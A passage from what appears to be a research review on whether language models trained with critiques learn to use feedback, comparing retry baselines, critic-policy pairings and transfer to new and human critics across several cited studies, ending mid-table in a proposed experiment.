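$$\max_\phi\ J(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\phi, \theta).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the critic and the policy, and $J$ is the expected score of the revision. Because both levels maximise the same $J$, the best solution is the same as for ordinary joint training, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds. In practice, Singh and colleagues add a penalty on the gap between the score the current policy achieves with the critic's feedback and the score a fully adapted policy would achieve. This favours critiques the policy can already use, and might discourage private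 codes that the policy would first have to learn.

On MATH-500, with 1B Llama models, accuracy after revision was 35.4 per cent with neither model trained, 38.0 with only the critic trained and 41.8 with both. Adding the penalty raised it to 46.6. Training both models clearly helped, but the gain could come from better criticism, better use of it, or behaviour specific to that pair.

ECHO provides indirect evidence on this. Li and colleagues asked an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether each new attempt had resolved the problem named in the critique. The share that did rose from about 75 per cent early in training to between 90 and 95 per cent late in training. Gemini had no part in the training, so the critiques must have kept much of their ordinary meaning. But the critiques also changed over this period, so the policy may have become better at following them, or the critic may have learned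 to ask for things the policy could do.

A direct test of transfer would be to train two critic-policy pairs separately, swap their critics and measure how far the scores fall. None of these three papers on joint training reports such a test for a policy that has learned to use critiques. Singh and colleagues combine Llama and Qwen models as critic and policy, with scores on MATH-500 between 44.6 and 48.7 per cent, but they appear to have trained each combination together, so every policy was tested with the critic it had trained with.

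## How much critiques improve revision at inference

When a model fails and then succeeds after a critique, the critique may have helped, or the model may only have needed another attempt. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.1 on each independent attempt has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, chance of solving it within ten attempts. If a critic commented on every failure, accuracy would rise steeply with the number of critiques even if the model ignored them all.

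Let acc@$K$ be the share of problems a model solves within $K$ attempts. The raw gain and the normalised gain are

$$\mathrm{gain@}K = \mathrm{acc@}K - \mathrm{acc@}1, \qquad \mathrm{ngain@}K = \frac{\mathrm{acc@}K - \mathrm{acc@}1}{1 - \mathrm{acc@}1}.$$

The normalised gain is the share of initially unsolved problems that the model goes on to solve. It makes models with different starting points easier to compare, since a model that starts at 90 per cent can gain at most 10 points. But neither gain shows what caused the improvement. For that, researchers need a retry baseline, in which the same model gets the same number of attempts and a plain request to try again replaces each critique. The part of the improvement that policy $\pi$ owes to critic $\kappa$ is then

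$$F(\pi, \kappa) = \mathrm{acc@}K(\pi, \kappa) - \mathrm{acc@}K(\pi, \text{retry}).$$

### Stopping at the first correct answer

Acc@$K$ counts a problem as solved once any attempt is correct, so it cannot fall as $K$ grows. To get the same benefit in practice, a user needs a verifier that recognises the correct attempt and ends the conversation. Many tasks have no such verifier.

Without a verifier, the model also revises answers that were already right. If a share $a$ of first answers is correct, and a revision corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the correct ones, accuracy changes by

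$$(1-a)\,c - a\,s.$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.3$, revision raises accuracy by 12 points if a verifier protects the correct answers. Without that protection, the gain falls to 6 points if revision spoils one correct answer in ten, and to zero if it spoils one in five. PaLM 2's revisions caused this kind of loss in the *LLMRefine* translation experiments. Results that rely on a verifier are therefore likely to overstate what a user would gain without one.

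The verifier affects the retry baseline too. A request to try again comes only after a failure, so it implies that the last answer was wrong.

### An early comparison

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise summaries and revise them. They distinguished "conditional refinement", in which the model revised its summary after seeing a critique, from "direct refinement", in which it revised without one. In one case, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. After a critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, the model added that the kingdom was in Minecraft.

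Saunders and colleagues found that larger models improved their summaries with or without a critique, while small models didn't improve either way. Revising with critiques worked better than direct revision when they used rejection sampling, generating several critiques and keeping a good one. This takes extra computation, so a fair comparison has to give direct revision as much. Later studies have the same problem because they usually match the number of attempts but don't count the computation used to write the critiques.

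### Thirteen models as students and teachers

The most thorough test with a retry baseline is the June 2026 study by Cupiał and colleagues. They paired thirteen open models in every combination of student and teacher, including each model with itself. The models came from the Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families and had between 1 and 120 billion parameters. The tasks were 512 math problems from Omni-MATH, 512 programming problems from Codeforces, 300 Linguini puzzles and 400 ARC-AGI puzzles.

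Each student had up to ten attempts and saw only its latest attempt and the comment on it. The teachers had no reference answers or solutions. In the retry condition, the student was prompted to revise and correct its previous solution. The table shows the average gain over ten attempts in percentage points. "Average teacher" is the mean over all thirteen teachers, and "best teacher" is the one each student did best with.

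| Task | Retry | Student's own comments | Average teacher | Best teacher | Retry gain as share of best-teacher gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 51% |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 50% |

Retrying alone produces about half as much improvement as the best teacher's critiques. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of critiques, because Cupiał and colleagues identified the best teacher for each student from the same results. Even if all thirteen teachers were equally good, chance could make one appear as much as three or four points better than average on 512 problems. Retrying alone produces 65 to 73 per cent as much improvement as the average teacher's critiques.

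Critiques looked far more valuable in the experiment that motivated Critique-GRPO, partly because GPT-4o had the reference answer when it wrote them. The experiment also used only problems the model had already failed four times, which removed most of the benefit of retrying. The apparent benefit of retrying therefore depends on which problems the researchers count.

The averages also combine very different results from individual students. On Codeforces, Llama 3.1 8B solved 14.5 per cent of the problems by retrying, 12.5 per cent with its own critiques and 45.9 per cent with critiques from Qwen3.5-4B, a model half its size. On Omni-MATH, even the best teacher's critiques helped GPT-OSS-120B very little. It solved 67.8 per cent of the problems by retrying, 69.7 per cent with that teacher's critiques and 61.5 per cent with its own.

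The student model's own comments helped more on Codeforces and ARC-AGI than on Omni-MATH and Linguini, but on the first two tasks it had extra information when it acted as its own teacher. On Codeforces it saw which tests had failed, and on ARC-AGI it saw a report on how its grid differed from the hidden correct one. Without such information, its comments added 4.0 points to the gain from retrying on Omni-MATH and 1.5 points on Linguini.

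### What else can raise the score

Some of the gain from retrying probably doesn't come from better problem-solving. Qwen3.5-27B answered only about 12 per cent of the Omni-MATH problems correctly on its first attempt, hardly more than Llama 3.1 8B, but reached 61.7 per cent by retrying. Many of its first answers may have exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens or broken the required format. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump at the second attempt can be a sign of such failures.

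On ARC-AGI, Gemma4-31B solved 10.5 per cent of the puzzles on its first attempt in the retry run and 53.3 per cent in the run with its own comments. It had not yet received a comment in either run, so something other than feedback must have differed. Without this model, the lead of self-written comments over retrying in final accuracy falls from 8.7 points to about 5.

Most of the gain from feedback comes early. Averaged over all pairs, the second attempt accounts for 31 to 58 per cent of the total gain, depending on the task, and the first five attempts for 71 to 87 per cent. These figures can help in deciding how many rounds to run, but they aren't evidence that the models used the comments, because retrying without feedback produces the same pattern. A model soon solves the problems it gets right half the time and is left with those it almost never solves.

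Accuracy also rose when the four Gemma models, as both teachers and students, could see the last five turns instead of just the last one. Averaged over the ten attempts, the gain was 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 on Codeforces. On Codeforces, accuracy rose by about 21 points for pairs whose teacher was the better programmer and 5 for the rest. This suggests that strong teachers learn from seeing the same mistake repeated, though students may also have benefited from seeing which answers had already failed.

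### Does the student matter more than the teacher?

Cupiał and colleagues conclude that interactive improvement depends mainly on the student. Across the 169 student-teacher pairs, the student's identity explains 80 to 96 per cent of the variation in gain, and the teacher's explains 1 to 13 per cent.

They take this as evidence that the ability to act on feedback is the main bottleneck. But a student's gain includes whatever it would have gained by retrying, which doesn't depend on the teacher. If every student ignored every comment, the student's identity would still explain nearly all the variation. Subtracting each student's retry gain from its gain with the best teacher removes 56 per cent of the variance between students on Omni-MATH and 66 per cent on Codeforces. Students differ in how much they gain from critiques, but less than the original comparison suggests.

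The same confusion affects comparisons between individual models. On Codeforces with feedback, averaged over teachers, GPT-OSS-120B went from 68.3 to 81.2 per cent and Gemma4-31B from 57.5 to 91.1. Their normalised gains are 41 and 79 per cent, and Cupiał and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model follows feedback. Yet when the models retried without feedback, GPT-OSS-120B gained 9.4 points and Gemma4-31B gained 27.1, so most of the difference was already there.

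For a given student, the choice of teacher still matters a good deal. Replacing a student's worst teacher with its best raised final accuracy by an average of 16 points on Omni-MATH and Codeforces, 12 on Linguini and 9 on ARC-AGI. A model's first-attempt score is only a rough guide to how well it teaches. In 30 to 41 per cent of comparisons, the teacher with the lower first-attempt score produced the better result. Gemma4-26B was the best mathematics teacher for ten of the thirteen students, including GPT-OSS-120B, whose first-attempt score was more than twice that of Gemma4-26B. Token limits may have lowered some first-attempt scores, so the ranking of models as solvers is uncertain.

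### Near-perfect feedback

Critiques might help less than hoped because the critic gives poor feedback. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by making the feedback as good as they could. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, where available, a full solution, and asked it to explain which step was wrong or how to reach the answer. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The models revising their answers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all since replaced by newer models. Each had up to ten attempts at each problem, with its whole history in view, and the problems came from nine sets.

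Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, the level a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. The target takes faulty feedback into account. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 per cent below it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and 3 to 8 per cent below it on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Both Claude models became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model exceeded 20 per cent on hexadecimal multiplication.

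For the Llama models, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the feedback with a bare statement that the answer was wrong, which comes close to a retry baseline. After ten attempts, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3 per cent of the AIME problems with full feedback and about 47 per cent with the bare statement. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5 and 85.9 per cent. The baseline is probably weak, because the Llama models always chose the most likely next token, which makes repeated answers more common. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected choice would get every question right by its fourth attempt, regardless of the feedback.

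OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the Claude models' remaining failures on four problem sets. It attributed 63 to 100 per cent of them to the student not following sound feedback, and at most 31 per cent to the feedback itself. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of its labels in a sample. The 100 per cent figures include the one for AIME, which rests on few cases because the set has only 30 problems.

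The label "feedback resistance" also covers quite different cases. A model may disregard a correction, or it may accept the correction but be unable to carry it out, which seems a likelier explanation for the hexadecimal results. It may also have good reason to disagree. In one example of resistance from Jiang and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout answers that the Green Revolution began with wheat. The feedback hints at an earlier crop without naming it, and the model answers "wheat" again, citing Norman Borlaug's work. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong.

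### Causes and remedies that Jiang and colleagues tried

On five-digit multiplication, the probability a model gave its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct that answer, so overconfidence does not seem to explain the failures there. Jiang and colleagues also estimated how familiar each question's subject was from the Wikipedia page views of the people and things in it, and this did not predict correction either. The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little effect. Different models got stuck on different questions, so defective or unusually hard questions are not the only cause.

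They also tried two remedies. The first, raising the sampling temperature by 0.15 per round, made answers more varied but hardly more accurate. The second was to draw 25 answers at the higher temperature, discard any whose final answer had already failed, and pick at random from the rest. This worked better and helped on every kind of task tested, though accuracy still fell short of the target.

This second remedy only prevents repetition, so the model doesn't need to understand the feedback. Repetition was also the main weakness of the single-turn policies in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. On multiple-choice questions, the remedy is close to eliminating options one by one. A model can therefore fail to improve because it repeats answers or, separately, because it has difficulty using criticism, and sampling methods that take little compute can reduce the first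 problem without affecting the second.

### What training with critiques changes

None of these models had been trained to use the feedback they received. To show that training improves feedback-following, researchers would have to compare $F(\pi, \kappa)$ for a policy trained with critiques and one trained without them. The DeepMind dialogue experiments report gains that grow over several turns, but they don't report this comparison. MulFeRL comes closest to making it.

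Li and colleagues had policies trained with GRPO, Critique-GRPO and MulFeRL revise their answers once, with either a critique from GPT-4o or only a verdict on whether the answer was right. The verdict-only condition is a slightly generous baseline for retrying without a critique, because a plain retry would not include that verdict. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Training | First answer | Revision after a verdict | Revision after a critique |
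|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GRPO | 39.6 | 41.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | MulFeRL | 46.3 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Critique-GRPO | 63.7 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MulFeRL | 68.4 | 69.1 | 72.1 |

Training with MulFeRL produces the best revisions, but also the best first answers. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a critique raised accuracy by 3.5 points after GRPO, 3.4 after Critique-GRPO and 3.7 after MulFeRL. These gains are nearly equal, even though GRPO training included no critiques.

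Excluding the gain from the verdict, the content of the critique added 2.1 points for the GRPO policy, 3.1 for Critique-GRPO and 3.0 for MulFeRL. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it added 2.4, 3.5 and 4.4 points. Training with critiques thus seems to have added one or two points to what a policy gains from reading one, somewhat more than the variation between runs would explain. However, both critique-trained policies had learned with GPT-4o's critiques, and MulFeRL also used the same prompts in training and testing, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with this critic.

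Li and colleagues also let the three Qwen3-4B-Instruct policies revise over several rounds on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. All three improved with more feedback, though the gains shrank in later rounds, and MulFeRL stayed ahead throughout. Its lead came from better first answers, of which 55.8 per cent were correct, compared with 51.1 for Critique-GRPO and 49.9 for GRPO. MulFeRL gained the least from a critique in the one-round test on the same benchmark, improving by 6.1 points, compared with 7.5 for Critique-GRPO and 6.6 for GRPO. Li and colleagues nevertheless interpret the multi-round results as evidence that MulFeRL can use feedback effectively.

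### Second answers after RLTF

Song and colleagues developed RLTF-SD and RLTF-FM to improve first answers, but they also measured revisions. Qwen3-235B was the critic in both training and testing. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the Knights and Knaves puzzles and on MATH500, after training on the DAPO problems. The normalised gains are calculated from these scores.

| Training | Puzzles: first answer | Puzzles: revision | Puzzles: normalised gain | MATH500: first answer | MATH500: revision | MATH500: normalised gain |
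|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 11.9 | 6 | 37.6 | 58.3 | 33 |
| GRPO, two turns | 35.2 | 63.6 | 44 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 35 |
| RLTF-SD | 80.2 | 89.6 | 47 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 39 |
| RLTF-FM | 88.0 | 91.0 | 25 | 56.7 | 77.1 | 47 |

On MATH500 the untrained model gained 20.7 points from a critique, as much as any trained policy. Training looks better when measured by normalised gain, the share of wrong answers corrected, because the trained policies had fewer wrong answers left to correct and those were probably harder. RLTF-FM corrected 47 per cent of its wrong answers, against 33 per cent for the untrained model. Its relative advantage was larger on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where a critique raised its accuracy from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent and the untrained model's from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent.

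On the puzzles, either measure can be misleading on its own. RLTF-FM has the smallest raw gain because it got only 24 of the 200 test puzzles wrong at first. It corrected about six of them, too few for its normalised gain of 25 per cent to mean much. The gain for two-turn GRPO is much better evidence that training improved revision, but it does not necessarily show that training improved the use of critiques. Each puzzle has five characters who are either truthful or not, so there are only 32 possible answers. A policy that had learned to change part of a rejected answer could do fairly well.

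Song and colleagues did not test these policies with a plain request to try again. They did train policies with a bare verdict in place of each critique, and revisions were less accurate on both the puzzles and MATH500, with both RLTF-SD and two-turn GRPO. This suggests the content of the critiques helped somewhat. But the feedback changed in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how much a given policy relied on the critiques it received during testing.

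### Rounds of self-feedback

RLTF-FM also trains the policy to predict critiques, so it can critique its own answers when no other critic is available. Song and colleagues tested this on the same two tasks with up to five rounds of self-feedback. They compared it with policies trained with multi-turn GRPO, and trained some of the policies to write better self-critiques by rewarding the revisions that followed. On the mathematics problems, this extra reward made little difference to how much a GRPO policy improved over the rounds, but adding the loss for predicting Qwen3-235B's critiques brought a marked improvement.

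Accuracy levelled off after a few rounds with or without the added loss. The policies trained to predict critiques improved more in those rounds but did not keep improving for longer.

There was no retry baseline here either. The GRPO policies partly substitute for one because they also criticised themselves and had the same number of rounds, so extra attempts alone cannot easily explain the difference. But predicting critiques may have made the policy better at solving the problems on a second try, whatever its self-critique said. Running the RLTF-FM policy for five rounds with its critiques removed would show whether it did.

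At test time, the policy critiqued its own answers, having learned to imitate the training critic, Qwen3-235B. That critic ended every critique by stating whether the answer was correct, and for this experiment Song and colleagues let the training conversations continue after a correct answer. The policy could therefore learn how the critic responds to correct answers, which gave it one advantage over the DeepMind student that learned to predict its teacher.

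## Whether feedback-following transfers to new critics

The policies trained with RLTF and MulFeRL mostly revised their answers using feedback from the same critic they had trained with. A user will comment in their own words and may know much less about the problem than that critic. Polezhaev and colleagues showed that a trained critic can help policies it wasn't trained with, but researchers have done much less to test whether a trained policy can use feedback from an unfamiliar critic.

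### Ways a critic can be new

A student in the DeepMind dialogues may pick up habits that work with its informed teacher and fail with other critics.

| New critic | What changes | A habit that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Another model of similar ability | Wording, length and order of the points | Acting only on the sentence where the old teacher usually named the error |
| A weaker or stronger model | How often comments are right, and how subtle they are | Trusting every comment to the same degree as before |
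| The same model in another style | Questions or brief orders replace explanations | Waiting for an explicit correction |
| A critic without the solution | The critic may not know whether the answer is right | Treating every comment as proof of a mistake |
| A person | Usually all of the above, and some wishes go unstated | Any of these |
| The policy itself | The critic has the same blind spots as the reviser | Expecting comments to contain new information |

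People differ from the training teacher in many ways, so a poor result with human critics would not show which difference caused it. Self-criticism changes the critic only partly. Klissarov and colleagues trained a student to predict its teacher's comments, which taught it to criticise in the teacher's style. When the student then revised using its own comments, they were in a familiar style but came from a critic that lacked the solution.

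### Why transfer could succeed or fail

Much of revising, such as checking whether an objection holds and redoing the faulty step, hardly depends on who wrote the critique. If training strengthens these skills, most of the benefit should carry over to a new critic. Pretraining also favours transfer, since it exposes a language model to corrections and arguments by a vast number of people before critique training begins. Cupiał and colleagues found that models without critique training could already use comments from many different teachers.

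But the reward doesn't favor these skills over a shortcut that works with the training critic, such as reading only the sentence where that critic usually puts the correction. The shortcut fails when a new critic puts something important elsewhere in the comment.

A policy can also learn how much to trust its critic. In the DeepMind dialogues, every comment means the verifier has rejected the answer. Suppose a user instead questions every answer, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time. The rule that a comment means a mistake, which held throughout training, would then be wrong 70 per cent of the time. Tayal and colleagues raise a similar concern, that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately. Such a habit does little harm while the teacher has the solution.

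If a teacher has seen the solution, its comments may accidentally reveal parts of it, and a policy could also learn to search for those parts. This would not help with a critic that has never seen the solution.

### Students with different training teachers

An experiment by Cook and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They trained students on olympiad mathematics with teachers of different strengths, then tested every student with the same teacher, Gemma 3 12B, so the students of stronger teachers faced a new and weaker critic at test time. The choice of training teacher mattered little. In a companion experiment with an untrained student, a stronger teacher at test time helped considerably more.

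Cook and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to use feedback from a partner no stronger than itself. The result is also some evidence that the skill transfers to new critics, because a student that had only adapted to a strong teacher's phrasing should have struggled with Gemma's.

However, two opposite effects could have cancelled out. Suppose that training with a stronger teacher raises any student's score by 3 points, and being tested with an unfamiliar teacher lowers it by 3. If the student trained with Gemma scores 50 when tested with Gemma, the student trained with the stronger teacher also scores 50 + 3 − 3 = 50 when tested with Gemma. Testing both students with both teachers would reveal the loss from unfamiliarity. If the stronger teacher's comments raise every student's score by 6 points more than Gemma's do, the four scores are as follows.

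| | Tested with Gemma | Tested with the stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with Gemma | 50 | 53 |
| Trained with the stronger teacher | 50 | 59 |

The familiar pairings average 54.5 and the unfamiliar ones 51.5, which recovers the 3 points. In general, if $V(\pi_A, B)$ is the score of a policy trained with critic $A$ and tested with critic $B$, the cost of unfamiliarity is

$$\tfrac12\big[V(\pi_A, A) + V(\pi_B, B)\big] - \tfrac12\big[V(\pi_A, B) + V(\pi_B, A)\big].$$

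If one teacher is generally better for training or for testing, that advantage appears once in each bracket and cancels. Cook and colleagues tested the trained students only with Gemma, so their results fill only the left-hand column of the table.

The result would also make sense if the students mainly learned to make better second attempts. If a student learns little from the content of its teacher's comments, it should matter little which teacher it trained with. A retry baseline for each student would help settle this.

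The teachers were all prompted models with privileged information. They had the same job and probably wrote in similar ways, so the experiment covers only a narrow range of changes in the critic's strength and underlying model. It doesn't cover human critics, or critics that lack the solution or often make mistakes. It still tests transfer much more directly than the comparison of critics for Critique-GRPO, where the trained policies received no critique at test time.

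### A different kind of feedback on code

Evidence that transfer can fail comes from programming. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives models nine combinations of feedback on their Python programs. Every combination includes compiler messages. Test results may be absent, partial or complete, and written comments may be absent, novice-level or expert-level. GPT-4o writes the comments at both levels. As a novice, it mostly puts the error messages into words, sometimes with bad advice. As an expert, it compares the program with a correct one and explains what to change.

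Two of the models in the study, called ReflectionCoder, are DeepSeek-Coder models further trained to revise code using complete test results and novice comments. The table shows the percentage of 1,140 problems that each model solved within ten rounds of feedback.

| Feedback | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | ReflectionCoder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | ReflectionCoder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 35.2 | 37.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
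| All tests, novice comments (as in training) | 48.2 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Expert comments, no tests | 82.8 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Expert comments, some tests | 82.5 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| Expert comments, all tests | 83.1 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 84.2 |

With the familiar feedback, the smaller ReflectionCoder led the model it came from by 2.2 points, the same as its lead in first answers. The larger one led by 0.6 points, or about seven problems. With expert comments, both solved fewer problems than their original models, by between 1.4 and 4.2 points. The larger gaps amount to more than 40 problems, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A second score, which gives less credit to later solutions, hardly differs between the original and trained models, so the loss is mostly in problems that take several rounds to solve.

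Han and colleagues also ran a cheaper version of the benchmark with stored conversations. Each model had to repair programs written by CodeLlama 7B using GPT-4o's comments, so DeepSeek-Coder and ReflectionCoder saw the same programs and feedback. ReflectionCoder solved fewer problems than DeepSeek-Coder with every combination of feedback, including the one it had trained on (56.2 against 58.0 per cent for the larger models and 51.6 against 52.9 per cent for the smaller ones). Its small lead with familiar feedback therefore did not extend to repairing another model's mistakes.

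Han and colleagues take their results as evidence that training on one combination of feedback can make a model worse at using others. That is plausible, but the comparison has no control trained on the same programs without feedback, and any extra training on narrow data might have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. The expert's comments also differ from the others more in what they contain than in who writes them. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that better feedback will always suit a policy trained on worse feedback.

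### A user who reveals the problem piece by piece

Cook and colleagues tested a larger change of style with Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark in which a simulated user gives the model one piece of a problem per turn. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or still fails after receiving every piece. For all the trained models in the table, training used only fully stated olympiad mathematics problems. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

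| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Mathematics, complete problem | Mathematics, in pieces | Code, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 | 51.5 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 63.7 | 51.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues | 94.1 | 69.9 | 54.8 |

In mathematics, the 95 per cent intervals for the trained models are 1 or 2 points either way, so the 6.2-point lead of dialogue training over single-turn training is unlikely to be due to chance. The two models did equally well on complete problems, so better mathematical ability does not explain the lead. Even supervised fine-tuning on successful dialogues reached 67.1 per cent. The lead in code is about half as large, but there the subject was new to the model as well as the kind of conversation.

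The simulated user's manner is very different from the training teacher's, and it supplies missing facts instead of criticising the answer. A model does well if it combines information from several turns and drops an early guess when a new fact rules it out. A student that had learned to give up earlier answers too readily would also benefit, but this habit could do harm when a critic objects to a correct answer. The result shows that dialogue training carries over to another form of conversation. This makes transfer to new critics more likely but does not test it.

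### New subjects with the same kind of teacher

Both DeepMind papers also report transfer from mathematics to programming. Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on mathematics dialogues, then tested it on LiveCodeBench with a teacher that had access to test results. Its first answers were about as good as the untrained model's, but it pulled ahead over later rounds. They also found transfer in the other direction when they trained on 2,000 programming problems and tested on olympiad mathematics. Klissarov and colleagues describe the same pattern from mathematics to programming. The two papers have so much in common that they hardly count as independent confirmation.

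These experiments show that the student did more than memorise useful responses to hints about mathematics, but they don't test whether the skill transfers to a new kind of critic. The programming teacher has the same role as the mathematics teacher, so a habit of reading only part of each comment, or of assuming that every comment signals a mistake, would work equally well with both. Only the teacher's information changes, which is a mild version of one of the shifts in the first table. A cleaner test would keep the mathematics problems and replace the teacher.

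Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash only on mathematics, then ran a wider set of tests with it. In three of these tests, a teacher again commented on each failure.

| Task | Untrained | Single-turn reinforcement learning | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (unfamiliar languages) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

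Linguini accounts for two thirds of the average 7-point gain over the untrained model. The gains on the other two tasks were 3.1 and 3.7 points. Cupiał and colleagues also found that showing the teacher the answer more than doubled the share of Linguini problems solved. A student that had learned to get information from a teacher who knows the answer would probably gain most on such a task. It might benefit much less from a critic who doesn't know the answer.

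### Tasks without a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues then tested the same model on ten tasks with no teacher, including games, a maze and conversations about a user's preferences. RL²F scored best on seven and beat the untrained model on eight.

| Task | Untrained | Single-turn reinforcement learning | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Connect Wall | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
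| Circuit decoding | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Twenty Questions | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Poker | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Word chaining | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The maze and Only Connect Wall, in which the player sorts clues into groups, account for about two thirds of the total gain. The average gain on the other eight tasks is 2 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Its printed averages are 51.65 for RL²F, 46.54 for single-turn reinforcement learning and 46.92 for the untrained model, but the listed task scores average 53.54, 48.34 and 48.77. The discrepancy barely changes RL²F's lead over the untrained model, which is 4.7 points on the printed averages and 4.8 on the recalculated ones.

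Klissarov and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a "fundamental cognitive capability" that extends far beyond mathematics. The improvement on the maze and the word puzzle suggests that the training changed something general, perhaps the readiness to drop a failed approach. But Wordle marks every letter of every guess, so a model that had become much better at using every kind of feedback should have gained more than 2.3 points there. None of these tasks includes a critic, so the results provide little evidence about how the model would respond to a new one.

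### Human critics

*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia et al., 2024) comes closest to testing a trained model with human critics. Non-experts taught robots by chat. PaLM 2 wrote code that set the robot's goals, the person watched the robot move and typed a correction, and the session continued until the person marked it as a success or a failure. The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2 to predict the rest of a session from any point, including what the person would type. At test time, the model sampled several continuations of the session, looked for a short one that ended in success, and sent the next reply from it.

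In blind comparisons on tasks outside the training data, this training raised the success rate by 26.9 per cent and cut the average number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9. On unfamiliar robots with unfamiliar commands, the success rate rose by 31.5 per cent. Some of the improvement must come from better code on the first try, which leaves less to correct. But users also rated more of the replies as correct responses to their latest message, which is a closer measure of feedback-following.

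These headline results concern new tasks and new robots, not new people. The method can also learn individual users' habits, because the prompt may include the user's name. Liang and colleagues did find some evidence of transfer between people when they labelled the most successful users' sessions "top-user" in training and applied that label to everybody at test time. This improved performance across all users and tasks, by 10.5 per cent on unseen tasks, although the top users had taught only 14 per cent of the tasks. What the model learned from the top users evidently helped it with others. However, it had also trained on other users' sessions, and the label may have prompted it to write better code without making it any better at following corrections.

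*Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2023) describes a model that corrects a faulty database query after reading a comment on it. The researchers trained the model on human comments about one program's mistakes and about 2,400 simulated comments about a second program's mistakes, then tested it on human comments about both. This is a sensible way to prepare a model for new mistakes, but the test does not hold out human critics, because people also wrote much of the training feedback.

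### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study seems to have trained a policy with one group of critics and tested it with a deliberately held-out group, with the controls needed to interpret the result, though one may exist that has attracted little notice. Such a study would not be difficult to design, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) sets a precedent for it on the teacher's side. It trains a tutor with judgements from Qwen3.6-27B, then tests it in simulated conversations where Gemini 3.7 Flash plays the pupil and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge. Neither Gemini model is used in training.

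The experiment should train one version of the policy with several critics from different model families and a second version with only one of those critics. If variety matters, the first version should do better with new critics. The held-out critics should include a model from an unused family, a much weaker model, one told to write in another style, one without the reference solution, a group of people, and the policy itself. As far as possible, each should differ from the training critics in only one respect, as in the design of Han and colleagues, where one model writes both novice and expert comments.

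Each critic must also be paired with an untrained copy of the policy, since a trained policy may score lower with a new critic simply because that critic is less helpful. Another control policy should train on dialogues in which every comment is "try again", so that it gets the same practice at second attempts as the trained policy. Every policy also needs a retry baseline at test time.

Human critics are the main expense, but storing their critiques would reduce it. People could comment once on a fixed set of wrong answers, and every policy would then revise the same answers using the same comments. Scheurer and colleagues measured three minutes per critique for short summaries. At that rate, 1,000 critiques would take about 50 hours, though critiques of mathematics would take longer. Han and colleagues found that stored conversations ranked models much as live ones did, with correlations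 between 0.82 and 0.99. Studying several rounds of feedback would still require live conversations, because stored critiques can't address a policy's latest revision.

Suppose the experiment produces these accuracies, in per cent.

| | Plain retry | Old critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 40 | 50 | 48 |
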